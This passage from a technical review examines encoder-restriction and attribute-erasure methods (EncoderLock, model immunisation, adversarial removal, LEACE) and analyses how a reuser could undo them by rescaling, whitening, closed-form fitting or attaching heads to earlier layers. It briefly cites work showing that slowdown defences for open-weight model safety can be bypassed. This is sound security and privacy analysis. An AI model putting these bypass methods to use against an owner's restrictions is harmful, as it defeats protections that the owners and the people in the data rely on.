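Each row of Z is the rescaled representation of one image, each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large. Fitting this head involves no random start, learning rate or stopping rule that could cause a poor result. If this head also scored about 18%, linear heads fitted to that many labels could not separate the digits, although a larger head might. If it scored 80%, the original result would have been a training failure.

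Ding and colleagues report only test accuracy, but accuracy on the training images would also be informative. A head with 100 million weights can normally memorise 730 labelled images, even if that doesn't help it classify new ones. High training accuracy with low test accuracy would suggest that the encoder had lost the information. If the heads gave constant answers on the training images too, either the vectors were nearly identical or training had failed.

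Some evidence favours a real loss of class information. The paper reports very little class structure in a t-SNE plot of USPS digits on the encoder restricted for MNIST-M → USPS. t-SNE adjusts its scale to the distances between neighbours, so clusters that had only shrunk should still be visible. However, larger differences unrelated to class could hide them, and the plotted encoder is not the one with sixteen heads. A new head on the plotted encoder scored 17.99%, which is two more correct images than always answering "0" would give.

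Attaching heads to earlier layers would show where in the network the classes can no longer be told apart. If the heads worked well up to a certain layer and failed after it, the changes at that point would be the cause. For comparison, a tester would need to attach heads to the same layers of the original encoder.

### A reuser who has the weights

An attacker could also read the output of an earlier layer. Ding and colleagues assume that the customer does not have the weights, and they did not test this attack. EncoderLock makes few changes to the network, and if most of them are in the later layers, the output of an earlier layer may be almost the same as in the original. The paper does not report which layers the changes affect.

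If the original encoder is public, as Facebook's is, the reuser can use that instead, unless the owner's version adds something valuable. In that case, the reuser could compare the two copies to find which weights differ and try restoring some of them, although this is harder if the owner has also retrained the rest of the network.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of EncoderLock, or an attack designed for it, since Ding and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security symposium in early 2025. Hong and colleagues attacked five methods with labelled data in their benchmark, but EncoderLock was not among them. The code is public, and someone who already had a restricted digit encoder could rescale its representations and fit a linear head in closed form in minutes.

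## Regularisers that act on the representation

The main version of EncoderLock needs labelled prohibited data and a fresh head in every round, because its penalty depends on a head's outputs. An owner can avoid both by computing the penalty from the representations. Researchers have used such penalties to move the prohibited domain away from the authorised one, to blur the prohibited classes together, and to make a new head slow to train. Of these, only blurring the classes would remove the information a reuser needs.

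### Moving the domains apart

Wang and colleagues designed NTL's loss to reward a large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two domains. Other researchers often use MMD for the opposite purpose. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes networks that use it to learn features that carry over from one domain to another.

The survey defines MMD through a function f that gives every representation a score. It compares the average score of authorised representations a with that of prohibited representations p, and takes the largest gap that any allowed function can produce:

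MMD = max over f of |E[f(a)] − E[f(p)]|.

The similarity measure k limits which functions count. Without a limit, multiplying the scores by a thousand would multiply the gap too. *Privacy-preserving Transfer Learning via Secure Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020) gives an equivalent definition. A mapping φ turns each representation into a longer vector, and MMD is the distance between the two domains' average vectors. Squaring that distance produces the three averages of similarities in NTL's formula, where k(z, z′) is the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′).

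In the two-number example, suppose training moves the prohibited inputs from 1 to 10 on the first axis, which marks the domain. The distance between the domains' average representations grows from 1 to 10, and the value of NTL's formula rises from 0.64 to 1.02. The two prohibited classes are still at +1 and −1 on the second axis, so a new head that uses only the second number still classifies every prohibited input correctly.

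NTL's formula contains a weak incentive to merge the classes, because the term E[k(p, p′)] grows when prohibited representations bunch together. Placing both prohibited classes at (10, 0) would raise the formula's value from 1.02 to 1.51. But the similarity falls so quickly with distance that this incentive has little effect on training. Moving the classes 0.1 closer together adds about 0.004 when they are 2 apart, but less than a ten-millionth when they are 4 apart. The formula also rewards bunching the authorised representations, which the owner does not want.

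Someone may still be able to use the same head on two domains when the distance between them is large. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) constructs two domains whose probability densities differ by 0.8 at every point, but each classifier in the family it considers has almost the same error on both.

*Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) applies the idea to text when the owner has no labels for the prohibited domain. Its loss raises the MMD and trains a second classifier to predict a text's domain from its representation. This classifier helps separate the domains more clearly, but in the two-number example it would need only the first number. Without labels, neither term can depend on the classes within the prohibited domain, so neither directly trains the encoder to merge them.

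### Blurring the classes without labels

Ding and colleagues designed a second version of EncoderLock for owners who have prohibited images but no labels. They call it unsupervised EncoderLock. It borrows a loss from self-supervised learning, which trains encoders on unlabelled images. The method makes altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring or blurring it. An encoder has a low contrastive loss if it gives copies of one image similar representations and gives different images dissimilar ones:

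L_con = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[ sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ) / Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ) ].

N is the number of images in a batch, zᵢ and z̃ᵢ are the representations of two copies of image i, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The loss is 0 if each image resembles only its own copy. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, each fraction is 1/N and the loss is log N, or 4.6 for a batch of 100.

The owner wants a low contrastive loss on authorised images and a high one on prohibited images, so the penalty has the same form as before:

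log(1 + α · L_con,auth / L_con,proh).

The method also chooses which weights to change by comparing the gradients of the two contrastive losses. It never trains a prohibited head.

The table shows, in per cent, how well new heads did on prohibited digits after this training. Each figure is an average over the other four digit sets, and the table includes the supervised version's figures for comparison.

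| Authorised set | VGG-11: label-free | VGG-11: supervised | ResNet-18: label-free | ResNet-18: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.7 | 14.8 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| USPS | 20.3 | 15.1 | 22.4 | 12.7 |
| SVHN | 45.7 | 20.9 | 33.1 | 11.7 |
| MNIST-M | 40.2 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 15.6 |
| Synthetic | 66.5 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 14.9 |

The label-free version works about as well as the supervised one when MNIST is authorised, but much less well when the authorised digits are in colour. NTL had a similar weakness. Over all 20 pairs, new heads averaged 37.9% accuracy on VGG-11 and 25.5% on ResNet-18 after label-free training, compared with 20.4% and 14.5% after supervised training. The label-free version still did better than the older methods on the nine pairs where Ding and colleagues tested every method. New heads reached between 28% and 29%, about half the figure for NTL and well under half that for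 CUTI.

Results vary widely between pairs. With USPS authorised and SVHN prohibited, label-free training reduced new-head accuracy on VGG-11 from 58.23% to 9.59%, lower than the 16.86% after supervised training. With SVHN authorised and synthetic digits prohibited, it reduced accuracy only from 96.96% to 94.01%, while supervised training reduced it to 15.66%. On ResNet-18, accuracy for this second pair was 88.9% after label-free training and 10.45% after supervised training. An encoder can therefore keep SVHN usable while making synthetic digits unusable by a standard new head, but training with the contrastive penalty did not produce such an encoder on either network.

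The 9.59% for USPS and SVHN may be a copying error, because the same number appears in another table for USPS and MNIST-M, for which the main table has 13.88%. The two sets of tables agree to within about 0.1 points on the other eight pairs they share.

On VGG-11, the label-free version lost an average of 0.6 points on authorised data, against 1.8 for the supervised version. Ding and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the other half of the penalty, which pushes the encoder to keep authorised images distinct. On ResNet-18, the label-free version lost slightly more than the supervised one, an average of 1.1 points against 0.9.

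### Whether changing heads are unnecessary

Ding and colleagues argue that the label-free version does not need a succession of heads, because it acts on the representation directly. They describe it as "always robust to different downstream heads", but their own results contradict this. On VGG-11, one ordinary head design reached 94.01% in the SVHN example. With synthetic digits authorised, the same design reached 86.75% on USPS, 76.68% on MNIST and 75.31% on SVHN. They tested sixteen head designs only on the supervised version.

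A penalty that rewards a higher contrastive loss may fail to hide classes, because the loss measures how well the encoder distinguishes individual images. Suppose a batch contains 100 prohibited digits, ten of each class, and the encoder initially distinguishes every image, giving a loss near 0. If the encoder instead gives all images of a digit the same vector, at right angles to the vectors of the other digits, each image matches ten images equally well and the loss rises to log 10, or 2.3. This is half the maximum, which the loss would reach if all 100 images had the same vector. The penalty therefore rewards the change, even though it makes the encoder well suited to reuse. A linear head could now classify every digit from one labelled example of each, because the encoder has discarded the differences within classes and kept those between them.

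This shows that a high loss does not guarantee blurred classes, but not that training reaches a high loss this way. Ding and colleagues found some small single-class clusters in a t-SNE plot of MNIST-M representations from a label-free encoder with MNIST authorised. They suggest that such clusters explain why new heads recover more accuracy after label-free training. For this pair, however, a new head on VGG-11 scored only 12.26%, compared with 18.05% after supervised training. If the plot comes from the same encoder as the 12.26% score, the combination of visible clusters and near-chance accuracy suggests that the head trained badly. Rescaling and closed-form fitting could expose such a failure here, as in the supervised version.

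The label-free and supervised versions differ in their labels as well as their heads, and the experiments do not separate the two, so they don't establish that changing heads would have rescued the label-free version. One test would be to give the owner labels and use them in a penalty on the representations, with no heads. If that version resisted new heads as well as supervised EncoderLock does, the labels would be the important difference.

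Leaving out the heads does not save computation either. For a ResNet-18 trained on full-size photographs, updating the weights took about 455 seconds with the contrastive loss. With the supervised loss, it took 59 seconds, plus another 53 to train a new head. An owner without labels also cannot measure new-head accuracy, so they cannot directly tell a success such as MNIST → MNIST-M from a failure such as SVHN → synthetic. A few hundred labels would be enough for that check, even if labelling a full training set is too expensive.

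### Restricting a theme with generated images

An owner may have no prohibited images, only a description of what the encoder should not do. For this case, Ding and colleagues built a data-free version called zero-shot EncoderLock. GPT-4 writes ten short descriptions of the prohibited theme, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into 1,000 pictures. A separate image encoder compares the pictures from different descriptions. If two descriptions produce similar pictures, GPT-4 rewrites them, and the process repeats until the similarities are low or stop falling. The owner uses the last set of pictures as the prohibited domain in label-free training.

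In the military vehicles example, "antique cannon" and "futuristic tank" produced similar pictures because both had a long barrel, so GPT-4 changed them to an artillery system and a combat vehicle. The final list goes well beyond road vehicles and includes a surveillance plane and a nuclear-powered deep-sea explorer.

The main test used ResNet-18 and the same real photographs of military vehicles as the supervised test. ImageNette was again the authorised dataset. The figures are new-head accuracies in per cent.

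| Encoder | What the owner needs | Military vehicles | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 60.55 | 96.59 |
| Supervised EncoderLock | Labelled photographs | 11.48 | 94.17 |
| Label-free | Unlabelled photographs | 18.34 | 93.43 |
| Data-free | A theme | 23.69 | 92.86 |

The less the owner knew, the weaker the restriction was and the more it harmed performance on authorised photographs. Still, the data-free version removed more than half of the original accuracy without using any real pictures of military vehicles.

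That result depends heavily on the descriptions and on the quality of the pictures. New heads reached 38.61% accuracy with GPT-4's first list, before any rewriting, and 41.81% with a list from military enthusiasts, even though the latter named sensible things such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Visual variety may matter more than accurate description, but with only three lists this could also be chance. Adding strong noise to the pictures raised new-head accuracy from 23.69% to 46.30%. Stopping the image generator after 5 steps instead of 50 raised it to 46.25%, though it made the pictures about ten times faster to produce.

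The side effect on images of weapons appeared with every version. The label-free penalty did more damage than the supervised one to domains that were neither authorised nor prohibited, which Ding and colleagues attribute to its acting on more general features. On the nine digit pairs, the supervised penalty did more damage. New heads averaged 57.7% on the three remaining digit sets after supervised training and 65.7% after label-free training, excluding the same two doubtful SVHN figures.

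Heat maps suggest how generated pictures can cause unintended damage. In an authorised photograph of a dog, the data-free encoders treated the green bush behind it differently than the original encoder did. Ding and colleagues think the generated pictures had linked green with camouflage. If so, the encoder learned to suppress a colour that happened to accompany the theme, and someone reusing it with photographs of desert vehicles might find it less restricted.

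They also measured accuracy when only a random part of the selected weights received its new values. Accuracy on the military photographs fell steadily as more weights changed, but accuracy on ImageNette and the other domains was lowest when about half had changed. Someone who restored a random half of the changed weights might therefore get a worse encoder than the restricted one, at least for permitted uses.

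On Facebook's vision transformer, label-free EncoderLock restricted military-vehicle classification more than the supervised version did. New heads scored 18.15% after label-free training, 21.56% after supervised training and 29.26% after data-free training. The supervised version remained best at preserving performance on ImageNette. Facebook had trained this encoder without labels, so a self-supervised penalty may suit it particularly well. But the 3.4-point gap could also be chance, since two digit results for supervised EncoderLock on the same pair differed by more than 17 points.

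### Making a new head slow to train

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, leave the classes distinguishable but try to make them slow to learn, and call the result an immunised model. Their theory covers a linear encoder, which multiplies the input by a square matrix θ, and a reuser who trains a linear head on its output by gradient descent with a squared-error loss.

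Gradient descent changes the head's weights step by step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. How quickly it works depends on the loss's Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The condition number is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min.

A sharp direction forces the reuser to take small steps, and small steps make slow progress along a flat direction. With a standard step size, the distance between the current weights w_t and the best weights w* obeys

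‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖².

For a linear encoder the Hessian is H = θᵀKθ, up to a constant, where K = XᵀX and each row of X is one input. Labels do not appear in it, so the owner needs only unlabelled prohibited inputs. Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if it meets three conditions:

- On the prohibited data, κ is much larger with the encoder than with the raw inputs.
- On the authorised data, κ is no larger with the encoder than with the raw inputs.
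- The authorised task can still reach about the same loss.

The training loss has one term for each condition, with adjustable weights between them:

R_ill(H_proh) + R_well(H_auth) + L_auth.

In terms of the curvatures σ, the two regularisers are

R_well = ½(σ_max² − mean of σ²) and R_ill = 2 / (mean of σ² − σ_min²).

R_well is zero when the loss curves equally in every direction. R_ill shrinks as the gap between the smallest curvature and the others widens. It also shrinks when all curvatures grow in proportion, even though κ stays the same. For example, doubling curvatures of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 cuts R_ill from 1.33 to 0.33 but leaves κ at 2. Zheng and colleagues still prove that, if the extreme curvatures are unique and the steps are small enough, their updates for R_well alone lower κ and their updates for R_ill alone raise it. They acknowledge that this guarantee may not hold when training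 combines all three terms.

The method also has a limit that resembles EncoderLock's trouble with similar domains. If the two datasets have the same principal directions in the same order, no linear encoder can maximise κ for one while lowering it for the other.

The experiments cover linear encoders and two image networks. The table compares κ for the linear encoders with its value on the raw inputs, and κ for the networks with its value on the original encoder.

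| Authorised → prohibited | Encoder | Change in prohibited κ | Change in authorised κ | Authorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot area → sale price of houses | Linear | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | – |
| One MNIST digit → another | Linear | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ImageNet → car models | ResNet-18 | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2 → 62.4 |
| ImageNet → car models | Vision transformer | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8 → 82.8 |
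| ImageNet → country of photograph | ResNet-18 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2 → 65.0 |
| ImageNet → country of photograph | Vision transformer | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8 → 83.2 |

The regularisers moved κ in the intended direction every time and succeeded on all 90 pairs of MNIST digits. Directly minimising the difference between the two condition numbers failed on 32 of them. On car models, new heads also learned more slowly on the immunised networks than on any of the alternatives.

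But these changes would hardly inconvenience a reuser. In the bound above, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to κ. On ResNet-18, a 2.4-fold increase in κ would turn ten minutes of head training into 24, and the owner loses almost six points of ImageNet accuracy in exchange. Even a 20.9-fold increase would add only a few hours. The estimates for the networks are also rough, because each Hessian came from 100 images, fewer than the 512 or 768 numbers in a representation.

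### Undoing the slowdown

Training could raise κ much further than this, and a large enough value would stop plain gradient descent. Suppose the encoder represents each prohibited image with two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the background, which is unrelated to the class. The second is +0.001 or −0.001 depending on the class. The second number is a thousandth the size of the first, and curvature scales with the square of size, so κ is one million.

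A reuser now trains a linear head to output +1 or −1 for the class. The correct weight on the second number is 1,000. At the standard step size, each step removes one millionth of the remaining error in that weight. After 10,000 steps the weight has moved about 1% of the way to its correct value, and getting halfway takes about 693,000 steps.

Accuracy can recover sooner than the weight, because only the sign of the score has to be right. After 10,000 steps, the second number contributes about ±0.01 to the score. With 1,000 labelled images, the background and the class would typically correlate by about 0.03 by chance, and the head would learn that useless pattern almost at once. The pattern would outweigh the second number at 10,000 steps, so the head would still be guessing, but it could classify well soon after 30,000.

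Closed-form fitting and rescaling save the reuser time here too. Exact least squares finds the weight of 1,000 in a single calculation. Multiplying the second number by 1,000 before training reduces κ to 1, so gradient descent finishes in one step.

The owner can make simple rescaling fail by mixing the directions. If a is the background and c is the class, the encoder could output a + 0.001c and a − 0.001c. Both numbers have a normal size, so standardising each one separately changes nothing, but the class can still be recovered from their difference, 0.002c. A reuser can find such directions by whitening, which computes how the numbers vary together across unlabelled images and then rescales every direction to the same size. For a few hundred numbers per image, this takes a computer seconds at most.

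Zheng and colleagues' definition is open to this objection. They note that an invertible linear encoder exactly preserves the best achievable loss on the authorised task. The same is true of the prohibited task, because a linear head can reverse any invertible matrix. They also discuss preconditioning, the standard name for transforming a problem to reduce κ, but all their simulated reusers use gradient descent. Their published training code includes a layer that corrects its updates with the inverse of the matrix that causes the slowness, and a reuser could remove the slowness by using that layer as the new head.

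A high κ does not always slow a reuser, even one who applies no remedy. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the convergence formula gives only an upper bound, so training can be fast even when the formula allows for slow training. In the two-number case, this would happen if the first number gave the class and the second gave the background. κ would still be a million, but a head would learn the class in one step.

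Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a second aim for language models: keeping the gradient of the harmful loss small near the released weights. They study reusers who retrain the model itself. If the reuser instead trains a linear head on a frozen encoder, the owner could shrink the gradient by making all representations smaller, but the reuser could scale them back up. For full retraining, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that an attacker can undo a broad class of slowing defences by adding layers, with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model.

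Someone who has an immunised network's weights can also bypass the immunisation by attaching a new head before the changed layers. Zheng and colleagues changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet-18 and the last block of the vision transformer, so a head attached just before those blocks would receive exactly what the original network computes there.

### When shrinking destroys information

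Rescaling works only if the small differences reach the reuser intact. Suppose the owner of an online service rounds every number to two decimal places. In the first version of the example, +0.001 and −0.001 both become 0.00, so no head can recover the class. The background, at +1 or −1, is unaffected.

Computer number formats can have the same effect without deliberate rounding. They keep a fixed number of significant digits, so even a coarse format can store 0.001 on its own. But in the mixed version, the class is encoded in the difference between 1.001 and 0.999. The 32-bit format common for representations keeps about seven digits and preserves that difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many AI systems use, both numbers become 1. Zheng and colleagues ran everything in 64-bit precision for numerical stability, so their experiments do not test this effect. Rosati and colleagues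 encountered it when they attacked their own defence for whole models with coarse rounding and simple rescaling, and the poor conditioning immediately made the computation unstable.

Random noise gives the owner finer control. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, the best possible head on the first version of the example gets 54% of the classes right. Multiplying the second number by 1,000 does not help, because it multiplies the noise too. The same noise would be harmless to a direction of normal size. Shrinking a direction and adding noise can therefore remove prohibited information without harming the authorised task, if the prohibited and authorised tasks depend on different directions.

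The protection weakens if the reuser can query the same image repeatedly. Averaging 100 answers cuts the noise to a tenth and raises the best accuracy to 84%, and averaging 10,000 makes accuracy almost perfect. An owner could always add the same noise to the answers for a given image, but a reuser could then submit copies that differ by a few pixels and average over those.

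## Hiding an attribute of permitted inputs

If an owner prohibits a whole domain, the encoder could give all the prohibited inputs the same vector, because the owner never needs them. This doesn't work for hiding an attribute, because the permitted task uses the same inputs. In the hospital example, that task is detecting a collapsed lung and the hidden attribute is the presence of a chest tube.

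As in that example, the permitted label and the hidden attribute may be correlated. Suppose each divides the inputs evenly and the two agree on 80% of them. Anyone with a perfect head for the label can then guess the attribute from its answers with 80% accuracy. No change to the representation can prevent this without making the label harder to predict, so the owner can only try to remove any further information about the attribute from the representation.

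### Early attempts with an adversary

The older approach trains the encoder against an adversary, a second head trained to predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg tried this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Their encoder was a small network that read a tweet word by word. One head predicted the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while the adversary predicted the author's race, gender or age. Each training step updated the adversary to lower its error and the encoder to raise that error. EncoderLock similarly trains against changing heads, but each head starts from scratch.

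After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new head with the same architecture as the adversary. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Permitted task | Hidden attribute | Fresh head, no removal | Fresh head, after removal | Permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
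| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 → 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 → 72.5 |

The adversaries' accuracy ended near 50% in every case, so an owner who relied on them would have thought the attribute was gone. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new head recovered race more accurately, at 59.7% compared with 56.0%. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and wording, so the race results partly measure dialect.

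Training against stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once cut the fresh head's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten, the model no longer learned the sentiment task at all. Periodically restarting the adversary from new weights brought no further improvement, which is a reason to be cautious about how much EncoderLock gains from its fresh heads.

Elazar and Goldberg also built a training set in which race and sentiment agreed in 80% of cases. They trained and tested the fresh head on balanced tweets so that it could not score well just by reading the sentiment. The head still scored 73.5% without removal and 60.6% with it, both higher than in the first row of the table. Training encourages the encoder to represent an attribute when it helps to predict the label.

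Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, repeated this kind of test on seven datasets of images, text and health records. They compared an adversary with a penalty on the estimated information that the representation carries about the attribute. The second method also makes the encoder forget details of the input in general. Their new heads had plenty of labels, for a set half the size of the original training data. Four of the results, in per cent:

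| Permitted task | Hidden attribute | Majority-class share | No removal | Adversary | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Gender of a face | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |

The information penalty almost hid the type of scene and lowered performance on the permitted task by only 1.6 points. But it failed badly when the permitted task was to recognise a person and the hidden attribute was whether two faces came from the same photograph. Accuracy on the permitted task fell from 77.3% to 29.6%, while a new head still identified the attribute correctly 82.0% of the time, compared with 88.0% before.

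Some of the low scores in the table also came from weak heads. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to predict the attribute, then trained a small converter to turn the censored vectors into that network's features. With the converter in front, a new head's accuracy after adversarial removal rose from 53.3% to 59.4% on race and from 12.6% to 19.7% on scenes. By the data-processing inequality, the converter cannot have added information, so the ordinary heads had failed to use some of the attribute information in the censored vectors. Against the information penalty, the converter raised accuracy by only about one point on both race and scenes.

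An owner may not be able to train an encoder to hide an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data. Encoders trained to recognise gender from faces of a single race still let a new head identify race among four groups with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as an encoder trained on all four groups.

Removing an attribute from one layer can also leave it available in others. When Song and Shmatikov applied a mild adversary to the last hidden layer of a gender classifier, a network built on an earlier layer was 7.4 points better at recognising people than one trained from scratch. A stronger adversary on the first layer removed this advantage at every layer but lowered gender accuracy by 4.5 points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 45. Song and Shmatikov fine-tuned the network in these tests instead of freezing the encoder, so the figures are only indirect evidence about new heads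 on a frozen encoder.

### Exact erasure against linear heads

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula instead of training networks against each other. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, edits finished representations so that every number in them has zero covariance with the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is equivalent to giving the two groups the same average vector.

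If both groups have the same average vector, no linear head does better than the best constant score under a convex loss such as log loss. A linear head's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some linear head has a lower log loss than any constant score.

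Many edits would equalise the averages, and LEACE makes the smallest in mean squared distance. Let μ be the average representation, Σ the covariance matrix of the representations and c the vector of covariances with the attribute. When Σ is invertible and the attribute has two values, the formula becomes

z′ = z − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c].

The fraction is a single number for each input, and its covariance with the attribute is 1, so subtracting c times that number removes c from the covariance and leaves zero. The edit deletes only one direction, however long the vector is.

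In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final representations of BERT, a language model. Linear heads could then predict gender no better than by guessing, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the head correctly predicted their profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, but refitting the profession head on the erased vectors widened it again to 15.8 points. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, so the vectors must still have carried information about gender that a linear head could use within professions.

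Erasing an attribute can reduce performance far more when the model itself relies on it. Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, from first to last. In LLaMA 7B, the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

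A representation can have the same average for both values of an attribute and still reveal the attribute completely. Suppose it contains two independent, normally distributed numbers, u and v, each with mean zero, and the attribute is the sign of their product. On its own, u gives no information about the attribute, because v is equally likely to be positive or negative. The same is true of v, so both covariances with the attribute are zero and LEACE changes nothing. Under log loss, the best linear head gives both answers equal probability for every input, but a quadratic head that computes uv is always right.

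As in the earlier two-bit example, the guarantee for linear heads covers loss but not accuracy. If u and v each have a standard deviation of 1, a head that predicts "positive" when u + v exceeds 0.95 and "negative" otherwise is right 62.5% of the time.

Belrose and colleagues do not claim protection against nonlinear heads. They conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear head from recovering the attribute while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the owner knows in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the representation, and the owner would have to break the encryption to find what to remove.

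### Leakage beyond the permitted label

He et al. raise a different objection, about what erasure targets and not just how strong it is. They distinguish marginal leakage, which is everything a representation reveals about the attribute, from conditional leakage, which is what it reveals to someone who already knows the permitted label. LEACE limits marginal leakage, but a hospital that shares X-rays for diagnosis needs to limit conditional leakage, because the diagnosis itself reveals some information about the attribute.

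The two differ in the 80% example. If the representation consists of the label and the attribute, each written as +1 or −1, LEACE reduces it to one informative number, the label minus 0.6 times the attribute. He et al. propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes the averages equal among inputs with the same label rather than across the whole population.

| Label | Attribute | Share of inputs | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
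|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| + | − | 10% | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| − | + | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| − | − | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

After LEACE, the representation averages zero for both values of the attribute, as the method guarantees. But someone who knows that the label is "+" can read the attribute perfectly, since 0.4 means "+" and 1.6 means "−". A nonlinear head can do this without knowing the label, because the four combinations of label and attribute have four different values. After TC-LEACE, only the label remains, so nobody can guess the attribute with more than 80% accuracy.

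LEACE also makes the permitted task harder. It reduces the gap on the first number between the two common cases, in which label and attribute agree, from 2 to 0.8. With some noise in the representations, a linear head for the label would sometimes confuse the two.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever a binary label and a binary attribute are associated. If a score is independent of the attribute once the label is known, its average in each attribute group depends only on the share of members with a positive label. That share differs between the groups, so the averages must differ too, unless the score has the same average for both labels. A representation with equal group averages therefore cannot support a linear head that is both useful for predicting the label and free of conditional leakage.

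### Chest tubes and faces

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a chest tube and in 11% of those without. RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, converted each image into a vector of 768 numbers, and the data were split by patient. The attackers trained logistic regression (a linear head) and a small neural network on erased vectors from patients whose images had not been used to fit the eraser, then kept whichever did better on validation data.

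The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC). For a tube detector, this is the probability that a random image with a tube gets a higher score than a random image without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting tubes from the true diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886.

| Head | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
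| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that after LEACE, the vectors still reveal a good deal about treatment among patients with the same diagnosis. An owner who looked only at the first row would think that LEACE had worked, because 0.804 is lower than what the diagnosis alone reveals. They would also think TC-LEACE was worse than LEACE, although the two leak about equally once the diagnosis is known.

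LEACE therefore reduced the linear diagnosis head's performance more than TC-LEACE did, without adding protection of this kind. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube, and collapsed lungs became harder to detect in treated patients than in untreated ones. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss. A neural network diagnosis head lost little performance under either method, but neither method stopped a neural network from finding the tube.

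Part of the remaining linear leakage comes from limited data. Only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, so TC-LEACE must estimate one of its directions from about 100 examples in each training split. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released vectors themselves, logistic regression scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. The guarantee holds as stated on the data used to fit the eraser, but only approximately on other data.

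Another method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, made the tube easier to detect. It raised the neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited vectors, depending on the encoder. The average difference is partly due to diagnosis, so among patients with the same diagnosis, subtracting it moves the vectors of those with a tube away from the vectors of those without one.

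The X-ray results cover only one pair of label and attribute. He and colleagues also tested four general image encoders on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of traits such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, linear heads for the hidden trait that saw only the vectors averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces, while neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Most of the pairs are only weakly associated, so LEACE only slightly reduced the performance of linear heads for the permitted trait, and TC-LEACE's advantage across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage was clear only in the most strongly associated third of pairs.

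### Brain recordings without a restriction

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) studied what recipients can learn from representations of EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The three encoders, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, had no restriction on attributes. The hidden attribute was the recording's spectrum, or how much of the signal lies at each frequency. Tai trained new heads on some people's recordings and tested them on other people's, then measured how much better the heads' predictions correlated with the true spectrum than predictions from random or shuffled vectors.

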